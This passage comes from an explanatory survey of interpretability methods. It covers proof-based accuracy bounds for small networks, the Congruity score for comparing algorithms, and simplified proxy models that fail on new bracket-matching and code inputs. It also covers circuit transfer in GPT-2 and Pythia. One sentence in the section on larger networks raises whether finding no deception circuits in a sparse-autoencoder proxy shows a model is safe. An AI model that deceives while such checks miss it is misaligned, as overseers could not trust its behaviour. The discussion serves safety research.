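| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

Attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on every list made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on lists that mix several other values. The cubic proof relies on this, which makes it about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

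To shorten the proof further, the verifier must avoid going through all combinations of three numbers, so it finds the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately. The resulting bound can be much looser than the true worst case. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another −10y, where y is 0 or 1. They always add up to 0, but their separate minimums are 0 and −10, which gives a bound of −10.

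If we know both parts depend mainly on y, we can combine them before looking for the minimum. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to regroup terms this way, which roughly doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

Proofs of the same length also tended to give tighter bounds when the explanation was more accurate. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. In the clearest case, how closely the networks followed this pattern explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

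Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. They knew that the head copies numbers but had no compact description of how its weights do this, so the verifier had to multiply out the matrices. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks, trained on lists of other lengths.

### Which group networks received a guarantee

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and ran three verifiers on each. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were essentially perfect. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. The speedup is modest for S₅ but should be greater for larger groups, because the ρ-set verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to check every input grows with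 the cube.

The coset verifier returned a bound of 0% in every experiment. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication.

When they inspected the networks without a good bound, they found that many differed from the ρ-set explanation in one of two ways:

- **Different directions.** The units did not all measure along the same direction, so they did not share labels. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.
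- **Missing combinations.** Some of the pairs of vectors that a complete circuit needs had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the complete sum, but they have not confirmed it.

The bound averaged 91.7% in the 55 networks with neither problem and 50.4% in all 100, which implies that it averaged almost zero in the other 45. The failed proofs in those networks reflected real gaps in the explanation. Test accuracy could not have revealed these gaps, because the networks still gave the right answers.

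### How small errors ruin a bound

A bound can also fail when the explanation is nearly right. Suppose a real network has 128 units, and each shifts a logit up or down by 0.02 from its ideal value. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.23. A verifier that uses only the size of the shifts has to allow for all of them going the same way, which gives a total of 2.56. That exceeds a lead of 1.5, so the bound falls to 0% even though the network is almost certainly right.

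The problem gets worse when one calculation feeds into another. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The single pattern approximates the product well, because its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. Gross and colleagues also tried to save time by approximating each matrix separately. Each error was small, but the verification had to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

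Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors don't build up, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because no known pattern explains how they combine. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up across a network's layers. They suggest that estimates of what typically happens could replace worst-case guarantees, although such estimates would not be proofs.

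A weak bound doesn't refute an explanation, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and a poor translation can give a weak bound even when the explanation is sound. The coset pattern was present in all 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks, yet the verifier based on it gave no guarantee for any of them. They acknowledge that some of the verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

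A tight bound from a short proof is much stronger evidence, since the explanation must have captured enough of the network to replace most of the checking. Interventions are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them, because a successful intervention may fit several explanations, as the experiments on addition modulo 53 showed. It makes sense to use both methods, and to treat a weak bound as a reason to inspect the network.

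Both sets of proofs cover networks with a single hidden or attention layer. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations because the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. But in May 2025 they described getting informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. They cited a forthcoming paper on fine-tuning a network to match its interpretation more closely, which would be done before trying to prove a bound.

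## Permutation detection: comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Swapping activations and proving accuracy bounds both require someone to propose an explanation first. Sun and Toneva ask whether we can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. Knowing this could save a lot of work. If a small language model does a task the same way as a large one, researchers can study the small model and apply the result to both. If networks solve a complicated task with the same algorithm as a simple one, researchers can start with the simple task.

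As in the first section, two interpretations (the paper's term for symbolic descriptions at a chosen level of detail) count as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The XOR formulas that differed only by negation are equivalent, because a network that fits one also fits the other once we flip the labels.

This principle turns a question about descriptions into a question about sets of networks, which we can sample without writing the descriptions down.

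### Variants, distances and a score

Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, compares two networks A and B in three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing or disabling parts outside its circuit. These parts don't affect the behaviour, so each variant should still use the original algorithm.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Check whether two variants of the same network are closer to each other than a variant of A is to a variant of B.

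If networks A and B use the same algorithm, B should look like another variant of A. Sun and Toneva explain in their conference slides that it should then be possible to change one network so that it resembles the other.

To compute the distance in step 2, we predict each network's activations from weighted sums of the other's and keep the larger of the two errors. If we reorder the hidden units of the two-unit |a − b| network from the first section, its distance from the original is zero, because every activation still has an exact copy in the other network.

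The three-unit network for |a − b| is further away. Its activations predict those of the two-unit network exactly, since h₁ = g₁ and h₂ = g₁ − g₂ + g₃, but the two-unit network's activations can't predict g₂. The pairs (5, 2) and (6, 3) both give h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, while g₂ is 5 for the first pair and 6 for the second. The two networks are therefore some distance apart, even though they run the same algorithm if the alignment map is allowed to use weighted sums. This is a good reason to compare distances with each other instead of setting a fixed cutoff.

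In each round, the procedure draws two variants of A and two of B. These are invented distances for four rounds:

| Round | Between two variants of A | Between two variants of B | Between A and B | Same-network pair closer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A only |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | B only |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A and B |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | B only |

Let p be the share of rounds in which the two variants of A are closer to each other than A is to B, and let q be the same share for B. The score is

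congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|

Here p is 2/4 and q is 3/4, so the congruity is 1 − |0.5 + 0.75 − 1| = 0.75. If the distance between A and B were 0.50 in every round, p and q would both be 1 and the congruity would be 0. If A's variants were indistinguishable from B's, p and q would both be about 0.5 and the congruity would be close to 1.

However, congruity can also be 1 when the two groups are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of A are all within 0.1 of each other, while those of B are scattered around them, 1.0 away from A and 1.4 away from each other. Then p is 1 and q is 0, which gives a congruity of 1. Reporting p and q separately would reveal such cases.

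### Six ways to check a permutation

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They used the 600 networks from the first section, which check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks follow six algorithms:

| Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the list, take the differences between neighbours, and check that they are all equal |
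| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, and check that the results are all equal |
| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, and check that the sums are all equal |
| 4 | Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check whether any two numbers are equal, then add neighbours and check whether the sums are all equal |
| 6 | Replace each number by how many numbers in the list are smaller, and check whether any two results are equal |

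The first four algorithms sort the list, and the last two look for duplicates, which Sun and Toneva call counting. Algorithms 1 and 6 both reject the shorter list 1, 2, 2. Algorithm 1 finds differences of 1 and 0, and algorithm 6 finds counts of 0, 1 and 1.

As worded, the algorithms are not all functionally equivalent. Algorithm 1 accepts a list of ten 4s because every difference is 0, and algorithm 3 accepts it too. Only ten of the ten billion possible lists consist of a single repeated number, so a random test set would almost certainly include none of them.

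Sun and Toneva wrote the algorithms in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiled each into a network. They then trained 100 new networks to match each compiled one in its internal steps as well as its outputs. To match the internal steps, they required swaps of activations to have matching effects in both networks. The new networks had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 values.

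Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. If pairs from the same algorithm were closer than pairs from different algorithms at least half of the time, these scores mean that they were closer in about 79% of comparisons for the sorting algorithms and 99.5% for sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva therefore suggest that congruity could measure how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

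The 0.43 figure may overstate how similar the different sorting algorithms are. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average over a four-by-four block of scores, which would include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons score close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is about 0.24. That is still well above 0.01, so the difference between the two broad approaches remains clear.

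The calibration supports the score but not the whole procedure. Sun and Toneva made the calibration variants by training new networks to follow a known program. Nobody has such a program for trained language models, so their variants have to be made by changing parts outside a circuit. The calibration doesn't show whether variants made this way cover enough of the networks that share an algorithm.

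### GPT-2 and Pythia

To test real language models, Sun and Toneva returned to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They based their expected result on two earlier papers. They cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, for the finding that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit. For Pythia, they cite Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, who found that Pythia models of different sizes use similar circuits, which differ from GPT-2's.

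The GPT-2 and Pythia circuits differ partly in their "copy suppression" heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared. These heads make GPT-2 worse at the task by lowering the score of the correct name, but they help Pythia by mostly lowering the score of the wrong name.

Tigges and colleagues also followed Pythia through training on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. As heads lost their roles, others took over. How much of the model's performance depended on each step of the algorithm stayed stable while the heads changed. So an algorithm can stay the same while different parts of the network carry it out, and Congruity is supposed to detect this kind of sameness.

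Sun and Toneva made ten variants each of GPT-2 and Pythia. They left the circuit unchanged and replaced the outputs of other attention heads with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia.

Two pairs did not fit this pattern. Pythia-160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the heads that copy the correct name may represent it in similar ways.

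These results agree with the earlier circuit studies, but they don't show that the score responds to the algorithm. All Pythia models share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure, so their activations could be similar even if they used different algorithms to complete the sentences. Tigges and colleagues also warn that their own findings may be specific to this family. A better test would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

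Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task. Whether it is enough depends on how much detail the interpretation needs. Tigges and colleagues report that the larger models' circuits include heads that detect repeated words, while Pythia-160M's circuit does not. Someone who studied only the small model could learn the general method but would miss these heads.

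### Predicting punctuation and naming parts of speech

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare two tasks in one model, GPT-2. In the simpler task, the model gets a prompt such as "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:" and has to continue with "adjective". The other task is predicting the next token in ordinary text, which involves so many abilities that nobody can write down an algorithm for it.

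The part-of-speech circuit was found by shuffling the labels in the examples, which disrupts the task, and then restoring the output of one attention head at a time to measure how much of the model's performance returned. Ten heads in the early and middle layers had the largest effect.

For next-token prediction, they took 100 sentences from web text and sorted the tokens into groups. They expected the task of naming parts of speech to resemble the prediction of tokens that depend mainly on grammar:

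| Tokens to predict | Congruity with naming parts of speech |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles and prepositions | No detectable difference from all tokens |
| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Higher, with a medium-sized effect |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, with a medium-sized effect |
| Punctuation in general, opening brackets and quotation marks | Higher, with a small effect |

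The order fits their expectation, since a full stop depends on whether the sentence is complete, while a comma can be a matter of emphasis. But they formed the groups using their own judgement of which tokens are grammatical and, unlike for permutations, had no known answer to check the result against.

The score for all tokens, 0.48, is also hard to interpret. It is higher than the average of 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and much higher than the 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task. Yet naming parts of speech probably doesn't have more in common with predicting arbitrary text than one sorting algorithm has with another. Both tasks ran on the same model, which may by itself raise the score. Scores from different experiments are therefore not on a common scale, and only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

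### What the method needs in advance

Measuring congruity does not require an explanation. Sun and Toneva say it requires only a list of parts that can be removed individually without changing the behaviour, and that existing methods produce such lists quickly even for large models. They therefore don't have to find the smallest circuit for the behaviour, a problem that is computationally intractable in general.

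This makes the method practical, but if two heads can stand in for each other, removing either one alone doesn't change the behaviour, so both go on the list. Removing both may break the behaviour or make the model produce it in a different way. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that this kind of compensation helped keep Pythia's performance stable. Checking the outputs of each variant would catch a broken behaviour but not a change of algorithm.

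The congruity score also depends on the size of the changes used to make the variants. If the changes are very small, all variants of a network stay close together, every other network looks distant, and the congruity falls to 0. Larger changes produce more overlap.

### What similar activations can establish

Sun and Toneva chose linear maps because many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Their theory also allows more flexible maps, but too much flexibility can make even unrelated computations match, as Sutter and colleagues showed for alignment maps.

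Linear distance does not ignore every parameter symmetry either. In the formal definition, the weighted sums can't increase the norm of any activation vector. The |a − b| example above left out this limit. If we rescale a hidden layer to double its activations, the permitted maps can't turn the old activations into the new ones, so the distance is no longer zero. An ordinary regression has no such limit and would correct for the change.

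Sun and Toneva prove an upper and a lower bound that connect activations to algorithms. They define the distance between two interpretations by taking the network in either set that is furthest from the other set, and measuring how far it is from the nearest network there. They call the greatest distance between two networks in one set its interpretive compression, here "width" for short. If we leave out error terms, the upper bound is

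distance between interpretations ≤ width of set 1 + width of set 2 + distance between activations

If the widths are 5 and 4 and the activations are 1 apart, the interpretations could still be up to 10 apart. A vague description fits many networks, so its set is wide. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar interpretations unless both descriptions are fairly detailed.

The lower bound is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations:

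distance between interpretations ≥ (distance between activations − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) ÷ (L + 1)

Here Δ is an upper bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ, and L is an upper bound on how much the step from circuit to activations can magnify a difference. δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors when linear maps predict each network's activations and outputs from each other.

As stated, this bound can't rule anything out. A lemma in the same paper shows that the distance between activations is never more than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. We can predict one network's activations from the other's by going through the two outputs, and the errors add up to at most that amount. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound only requires a distance to be at least zero or some negative number.

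The δ terms can also be large in very simple networks. The two-unit |a − b| network outputs 3 for both (5, 2) and (2, 5), but its activations are 3 and 0 for the first input and 0 and 3 for the second, so they can't be determined from the output. The evidence that Congruity separates algorithms with the same outputs therefore comes from the permutation experiment, not from this theorem.

Activations also depend on the chosen inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) argues that measures based on observed behaviour miss mechanisms that matter only out of distribution, while measures that compare raw weights disregard symmetries. The paper proposes tensor similarity, which uses the weights but is unaffected by these symmetries. It applies to a class of tensor-based models and captures functional equivalence over all inputs. Congruity is instead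 meant to distinguish a sorting network from a counting network even if their outputs always match.

### Why the level of abstraction has to be chosen

It would be convenient to say that two networks use the same algorithm if some description, at any level of detail, fits both. Sun and Toneva prove that this would reduce "same algorithm" to "same function". Take a sorting network and a counting network that always give the same answer. They can be matched in three ways:

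- Drop all intermediate variables. The description "this input gives this output" then fits both networks.
- Build a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their answers. It gives the same output as before, and each original network is an abstraction of it.
- If each network has an unused part, relabel the states of one as states of the other. A single real number can encode a whole list of numbers, for example by alternating their digits, so 0.35 and 0.72 become 0.3752. One unused unit therefore has room for everything the other network computes.

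The last construction shows that fixing the variables isn't enough, because an unrestricted alignment map could hide one network inside the unused part of another. A definition of equivalence has to specify both a particular set of variables and a limited class of maps.

The level at which Congruity compares networks depends on which changes to a network count as harmless. The permutation networks had to keep every step of their original program, so algorithms 1 and 4 counted as different. If we also allowed changes to the steps after sorting, networks for both algorithms would belong to one set, "sort, then check", and their congruity should rise. Users don't have to name the algorithm, but they must decide which changes would leave it the same. Even when the score is high, someone still has to interpret one of the networks to learn what the shared algorithm is, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge.

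## Bracket matching: simplified models that fail on new inputs

Sun and Toneva's score depends on which inputs they use to compare two networks, and the same problem arises when we compare a network with a simplified version of itself. Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by plotting only the few directions in which its activations vary most. If we run the network using only those directions, we get a proxy model whose behavior we can compare with the original's. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests such proxy models on small transformers whose task has an exact solution.

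### Finding the bracket to close

The task uses strings made from 20 types of brackets. Brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened, so `{()}` is allowed and `{(})` is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeds 10 in the training strings. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. If that is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues scored only predictions of closing brackets that come at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

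Their networks have two layers with one attention head each. This is enough for an algorithm that Yao and colleagues designed by hand in 2021. The first layer counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages these values over all positions so far. Multiplying the average by the position gives the depth:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | { | ( | ) | ( | ) |
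| Average so far | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second layer looks for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. At position 5 the depth is 1, and the only opening bracket at that depth is the { at the start, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be }.

The trained networks appear to do something similar. The first head attends to the whole string and gives opening and closing brackets opposite values, but it puts extra weight on the start of the string. Its values also contain each bracket's type and position, which counting doesn't require. In the second layer, the direction of the queries and keys depends on depth, and their length grows with position, so a query's dot product is highest with the key of the latest bracket at the right depth.

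### Three simplifications and three kinds of test

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second layer's attention. One proxy reduces the keys and queries, which are lists of 32 numbers, to a few dimensions, keeping the directions that account for most of their variation in 1,000 training strings. Another sorts the keys and the queries from those strings into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster, much as Omlin and Giles grouped the states of recurrent networks. The last proxy, which requires no data, gives all the attention to the bracket with the highest score.

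The test strings differ from the training strings in three ways. These examples assume that the only training string is `{()}`:

| Test set | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | `({})` | The bracket types |
| Unseen structures | `{}()` | The order of opening and closing |
| Greater depth | `{({})}` | More levels of nesting, up to 20 in the experiment |

The original networks were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate at greater depth. A proxy with only four dimensions agreed with the original on nearly 100% of seen structures but often differed on unseen ones. Clustering produced a similar gap. All-or-nothing attention matched the original well on seen and unseen structures. The match was worse at greater depth because the proxy was slightly more accurate than the original.

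An ordinary random test set would have exposed the four-dimensional proxy's weakness on unseen structures. Even 28 brackets can form more than 2.6 million structures, so nearly every new string drawn from the training distribution has an unseen one. Friedman and colleagues also tested such strings, and the results were almost the same as on long strings with unseen structures. The strings with seen structures are the unusual ones, because none is longer than 30 symbols. The all-or-nothing proxy is a better example of failure out of distribution, because it passed every test except the one with deeper nesting.

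### Why a proxy can do worse or better than the original

An invented example shows how both errors can arise. Suppose the key of an opening bracket consists of two numbers that depend on its depth, and queries use the same code:

| Depth | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (−3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, −1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) |

The first number separates odd depths from even ones, and the second separates depths that are two levels apart. The score for a query and a key is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. A query at depth 1 scores 10 with a key at depth 1, 8 with a key at depth 3, and −8 or −10 with keys at even depths. Each bracket's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its score.

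In strings that never go deeper than 2, the second number is always 1, so the first accounts for all the variation. A proxy that keeps only the first number makes no mistakes on these strings. But it can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 3, because both score 9. Take the string `{(()()())`, which goes down to depth 3 three times and then returns to depth 1. The next closing bracket has to be }, so the attention should go to the { at the start. This is the share it gets, counting only opening brackets:

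| Version | No visits to depth 3 | Three visits | Ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 71% | 42% |
| First number only | 100% | 25% | 9% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the network closes whichever bracket type gets the most attention. The original network is then right after three visits but wrong after ten. The one-number proxy understates what the original can do because it is already wrong after three visits, while the all-or-nothing proxy overstates it because it is still right after ten.

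The one-number proxy would still fail if we collected data from deeper strings. Even if all four depths were equally common, the first number would account for 90% of the variance, and the proxy would discard the second. Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations a proxy keeps, but the computation may depend on a small part of it. Friedman and colleagues point out that how strongly a network represents a feature can reflect how common the feature was in training or how hard it is to compute.

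Their networks make mistakes similar to those in the example. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. At familiar depths, when the original network or its eight-dimensional proxy predicts the wrong bracket, it tends to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. The two diverge beyond depth 10, and at depths 11 and 12 the original often succeeds where the proxy fails. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may use additional directions for deep brackets, which an analysis of shallower strings would miss.

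All-or-nothing attention helped most at the greatest depths and where the original model already gave the right bracket the highest score. In those cases, the original model erred by giving too much attention to other brackets. Someone who studied only the all-or-nothing proxy could not predict these errors.

### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the dimension reduction on larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and, for the characters that the original model had predicted correctly, measured how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

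Greater bracket depth made no clear difference here. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket, so a network can predict it without tracking depth precisely. The type of character mattered more, with larger gaps between languages for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller gaps for spaces and Java keywords.

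The largest gap came from one head that seemed to be an induction head, meaning that it copied repeated names by attending to what followed their earlier occurrences. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. An average over all heads would partly hide this drop, because simplifying most heads had much less effect.

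The gap doesn't appear on every kind of new input. In a separate task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. Simplifying their attention caused a small gap on longer sequences but no visible gap on new combinations with the verb "jump".

### Inspecting one component at a time

Friedman and colleagues base their account of the second step on inspecting a single attention head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of evidence can't identify the algorithm, because networks can match brackets with very different attention patterns.

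For example, a network could keep a total for each bracket type at each depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its total and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. After `{()`, the total is 1 for `{` at depth 1 and 0 for `(` at depth 2, so only `{` is still open. The second head can collect these totals by attending equally to every position, and the MLP after it can find the deepest bracket that is still open. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can handle strings of any length in this language with uniform attention, so we would learn nothing about brackets from its attention pattern.

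More generally, they consider networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a network can be correct on inputs of every length only if each matching pair cancels out in the second layer's attention. Many attention patterns satisfy this balance condition, including uniform attention and the pattern that picks out the latest unmatched bracket.

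Trained networks also vary in their attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points on two bracket types nested up to four deep. All were at least 97% accurate, but on one test string their attention patterns differed by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from differences in the first layer, which someone looking only at the second head would not see.

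Wen and colleagues also prove that a single weight matrix isn't enough to identify the function a network computes. From a large enough random transformer, we can almost always delete weights in two different ways to get two networks that share a chosen matrix but compute different functions. This proves that misleading matrices exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are in trained networks.

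Neither result rules out analysing the network as a whole. The balance condition predicts behaviour on new inputs, since a network in which matching pairs fail to cancel should have trouble with long strings. Wen and colleagues tested this on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. Networks that violated the condition more were less accurate, and a training penalty that reduced the violations improved accuracy.

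Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened on several parts of networks trained on 20 bracket types and nesting depths of up to 10. In their widest networks, the second head gave the correct opening bracket at least 98% of its attention. They then tested harder versions of the language. Blocking attention to that bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

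Depth could also be read from the activations of these networks, but how important it seems depends on where we intervene. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the directions encoding depth help to steer the second head's attention. Removing these directions from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy. Alone, this result would suggest that the two-step algorithm is wrong.

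### Rules that agree on all the training data

In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the same rule gives the correct answer at every depth. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used training data that fit two different rules. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who looked for groups of inputs within which swaps work.) They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both tests, so a network could learn to check nesting or only to count brackets.

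All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of input. They differed on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are improperly nested. Some networks rejected all of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted them all, as the counting rule requires. A few accepted those that began with an opening bracket, although they did not follow this rule on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

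Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention on familiar strings separated positions with too many closing brackets from the rest. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings, so observing attention alone helped to predict behaviour out of distribution. To test whether the heads caused that behaviour, the researchers made all attention uniform, the opposite simplification to making it all-or-nothing. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed the responses to new ones, making some networks worse at applying the nesting rule and others better.

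The effects of this change on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Testing only on familiar strings would have suggested that attention patterns hardly matter. The networks may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the change on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. The prediction from attention patterns relies on a correlation across hundreds of networks, so it can be wrong about any one of them.

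### Larger networks

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. Their experiments show that a proxy can fail in this way, but not how often the proxies used for large language models do.

Many of those proxies use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from those features (*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, 2026). Running the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations gives the proxy. Barez and colleagues ask whether finding no "deception circuits" in such a proxy would show that the original model is safe. It would not if the proxy produced the same outputs through a different computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*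 (2026) cites evidence that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features fail when the data change.

Variance explained is an unreliable guide here too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) replaced MLPs in Google's language model Gemma 3 4B in two ways. One used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with a few active features. The other kept a few of the MLP's own neurons and applied a learned linear correction. The second method left much more of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained but changed the model's predictions less. Some of the variation that transcoders reproduce therefore has little effect on those predictions.

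Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a more direct test on larger models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, keeping 5% of the connections. They tested each circuit on a variant of its task, such as sentences with three names instead of two. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on the variant than a circuit extracted from that variant, by more than chance variation would explain.

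| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Transfer worked both ways in only 43 of 136 pairs. The total mostly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Some of the failures may be small, but others are not. In the 7-billion-weight model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task, where 1 means it fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. It scored 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

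Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can score highly even if it combines more than one mechanism. A circuit extracted from a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from the separate addition and box circuits.

Some descriptions of larger models do predict behaviour on new inputs. According to Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted a language model's errors on out-of-distribution inputs better than features with no causal role.

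*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete example that also involves brackets. It describes language models trained on Python code with most weights forced to be zero, which made their circuits much smaller. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an opening-bracket signal over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Unlike the first step of the two-step algorithm, the circuit doesn't correct for length, so two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100.

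This account predicts that the model will treat long nested lists as flat, and that stray opening brackets earlier in the text will cause errors. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability with unrestricted weights. However, they chose to interpret circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

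## Lists and sentences: replacing a network's encoding with an equation

Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use one equation to replace everything a network does to turn its input into activations, then check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

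### Pairing each element with its position

The activations that represent an input are its encoding. The simplest way to encode a sentence is to give each word a vector (a list of numbers) and add the vectors. But then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same encoding, because addition ignores order. The encoding also has to record which word goes in which position, and cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1987 Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the new paper, introduced one solution, called tensor product representations.

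A tensor product representation divides the input into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. In "cats chase dogs" the fillers are the three words, and the roles could be subject, verb and object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in f by each number in r, so (2, 5) and (1, 3) give 2, 6, 5 and 15. We add up these products for all the filler–role pairs in the input and apply a linear transformation:

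encoding = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here W is a table of weights that mixes the numbers, and b is a list of constants.

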